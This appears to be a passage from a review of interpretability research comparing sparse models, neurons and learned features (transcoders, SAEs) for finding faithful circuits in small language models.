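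According to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, for both training and use. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Removing weights after training would take less computing power, but *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that this did not make circuits smaller in an image model, and in some cases made them slightly larger.

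Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. If this method works in larger models, researchers could identify a circuit in the sparse model and test it in the dense one, although the translation would introduce its own error.

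### Training with sparse activity

The model in *Sparse Transformer* has ordinary weights but limits how many neurons can be active. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK step keeps the eight largest activations. To measure how easy the neurons are to label, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 of them and then use the descriptions to decide whether each neuron was active on new excerpts. It was right 87 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It scored 60 per cent on a dense model with the same loss and 67 per cent on a dense model with as many neurons, so extra neurons alone do not explain the sparse model's higher score.

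The circuit that predicts "eat" in the story about a hungry character has 11 neurons. With only these neurons active, the probability of "eat" is 95 per cent of its original value, and without them it falls to 20 per cent. Of 15 further prompts, 14 reached the same level of faithfulness with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. As with the circuits in Llama, attention still runs normally in these tests. The design does not require a neuron to depend only on the previous block.

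Limiting activity requires fewer extra neurons than limiting weights, at least in small models. The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons in each layer as the dense model with the same loss, which has 1,024. Across 35 models, loss was roughly proportional to M^(−0.038) K^(−0.015), where M is proportional to the number of neurons and K is the number allowed to be active. Lowering K from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by about 3 per cent, unless the model is given about 2.3 times as many neurons. All of these models were trained on short children's stories, so it is unclear whether the same trade-off would hold for models with much more to represent.

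### Learned features or the network's own neurons

*Sparse Transformer* also offers some of the clearest evidence for using learned features to explain networks. The researchers trained a dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which has 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", words after "together" and expressions of time. If ordinary networks store features this way, labelling their neurons one by one won't explain them, and a larger set of learned units is the natural remedy. But because the dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse one, the experiment shows how compression affects features, and doesn't establish how far ordinary training has the same effect.

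Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with two types of transcoder in a model with ordinary training. Both types did substantially better than neurons on all their measures of how complete and easy to interpret the explanations were. To make neurons sparse, they set every activation below a threshold to zero. This may have put neurons at a disadvantage, because zero ablation can remove more than a feature. Arora and colleagues used mean ablation and found that neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits, though mainly on verb agreement.

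Unlike learned features, neurons are part of the network. Together with everything else that writes to the residual stream, they account for a later neuron's input exactly, so any remaining effect can't be due to reconstruction error. An explainer who finds that an earlier learned feature improves a prediction first has to rule out that the information was in the reconstruction error. Neurons also require no second model, and Ameisen and colleagues say their own method can give useful results with neurons in place of transcoders.

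A fair comparison would use the same prompts, the same number of units and the same kind of ablation for both, and would count a transcoder's error nodes as unexplained units. It would also need many kinds of text, since learned features are mainly useful if they keep the same meaning across texts.
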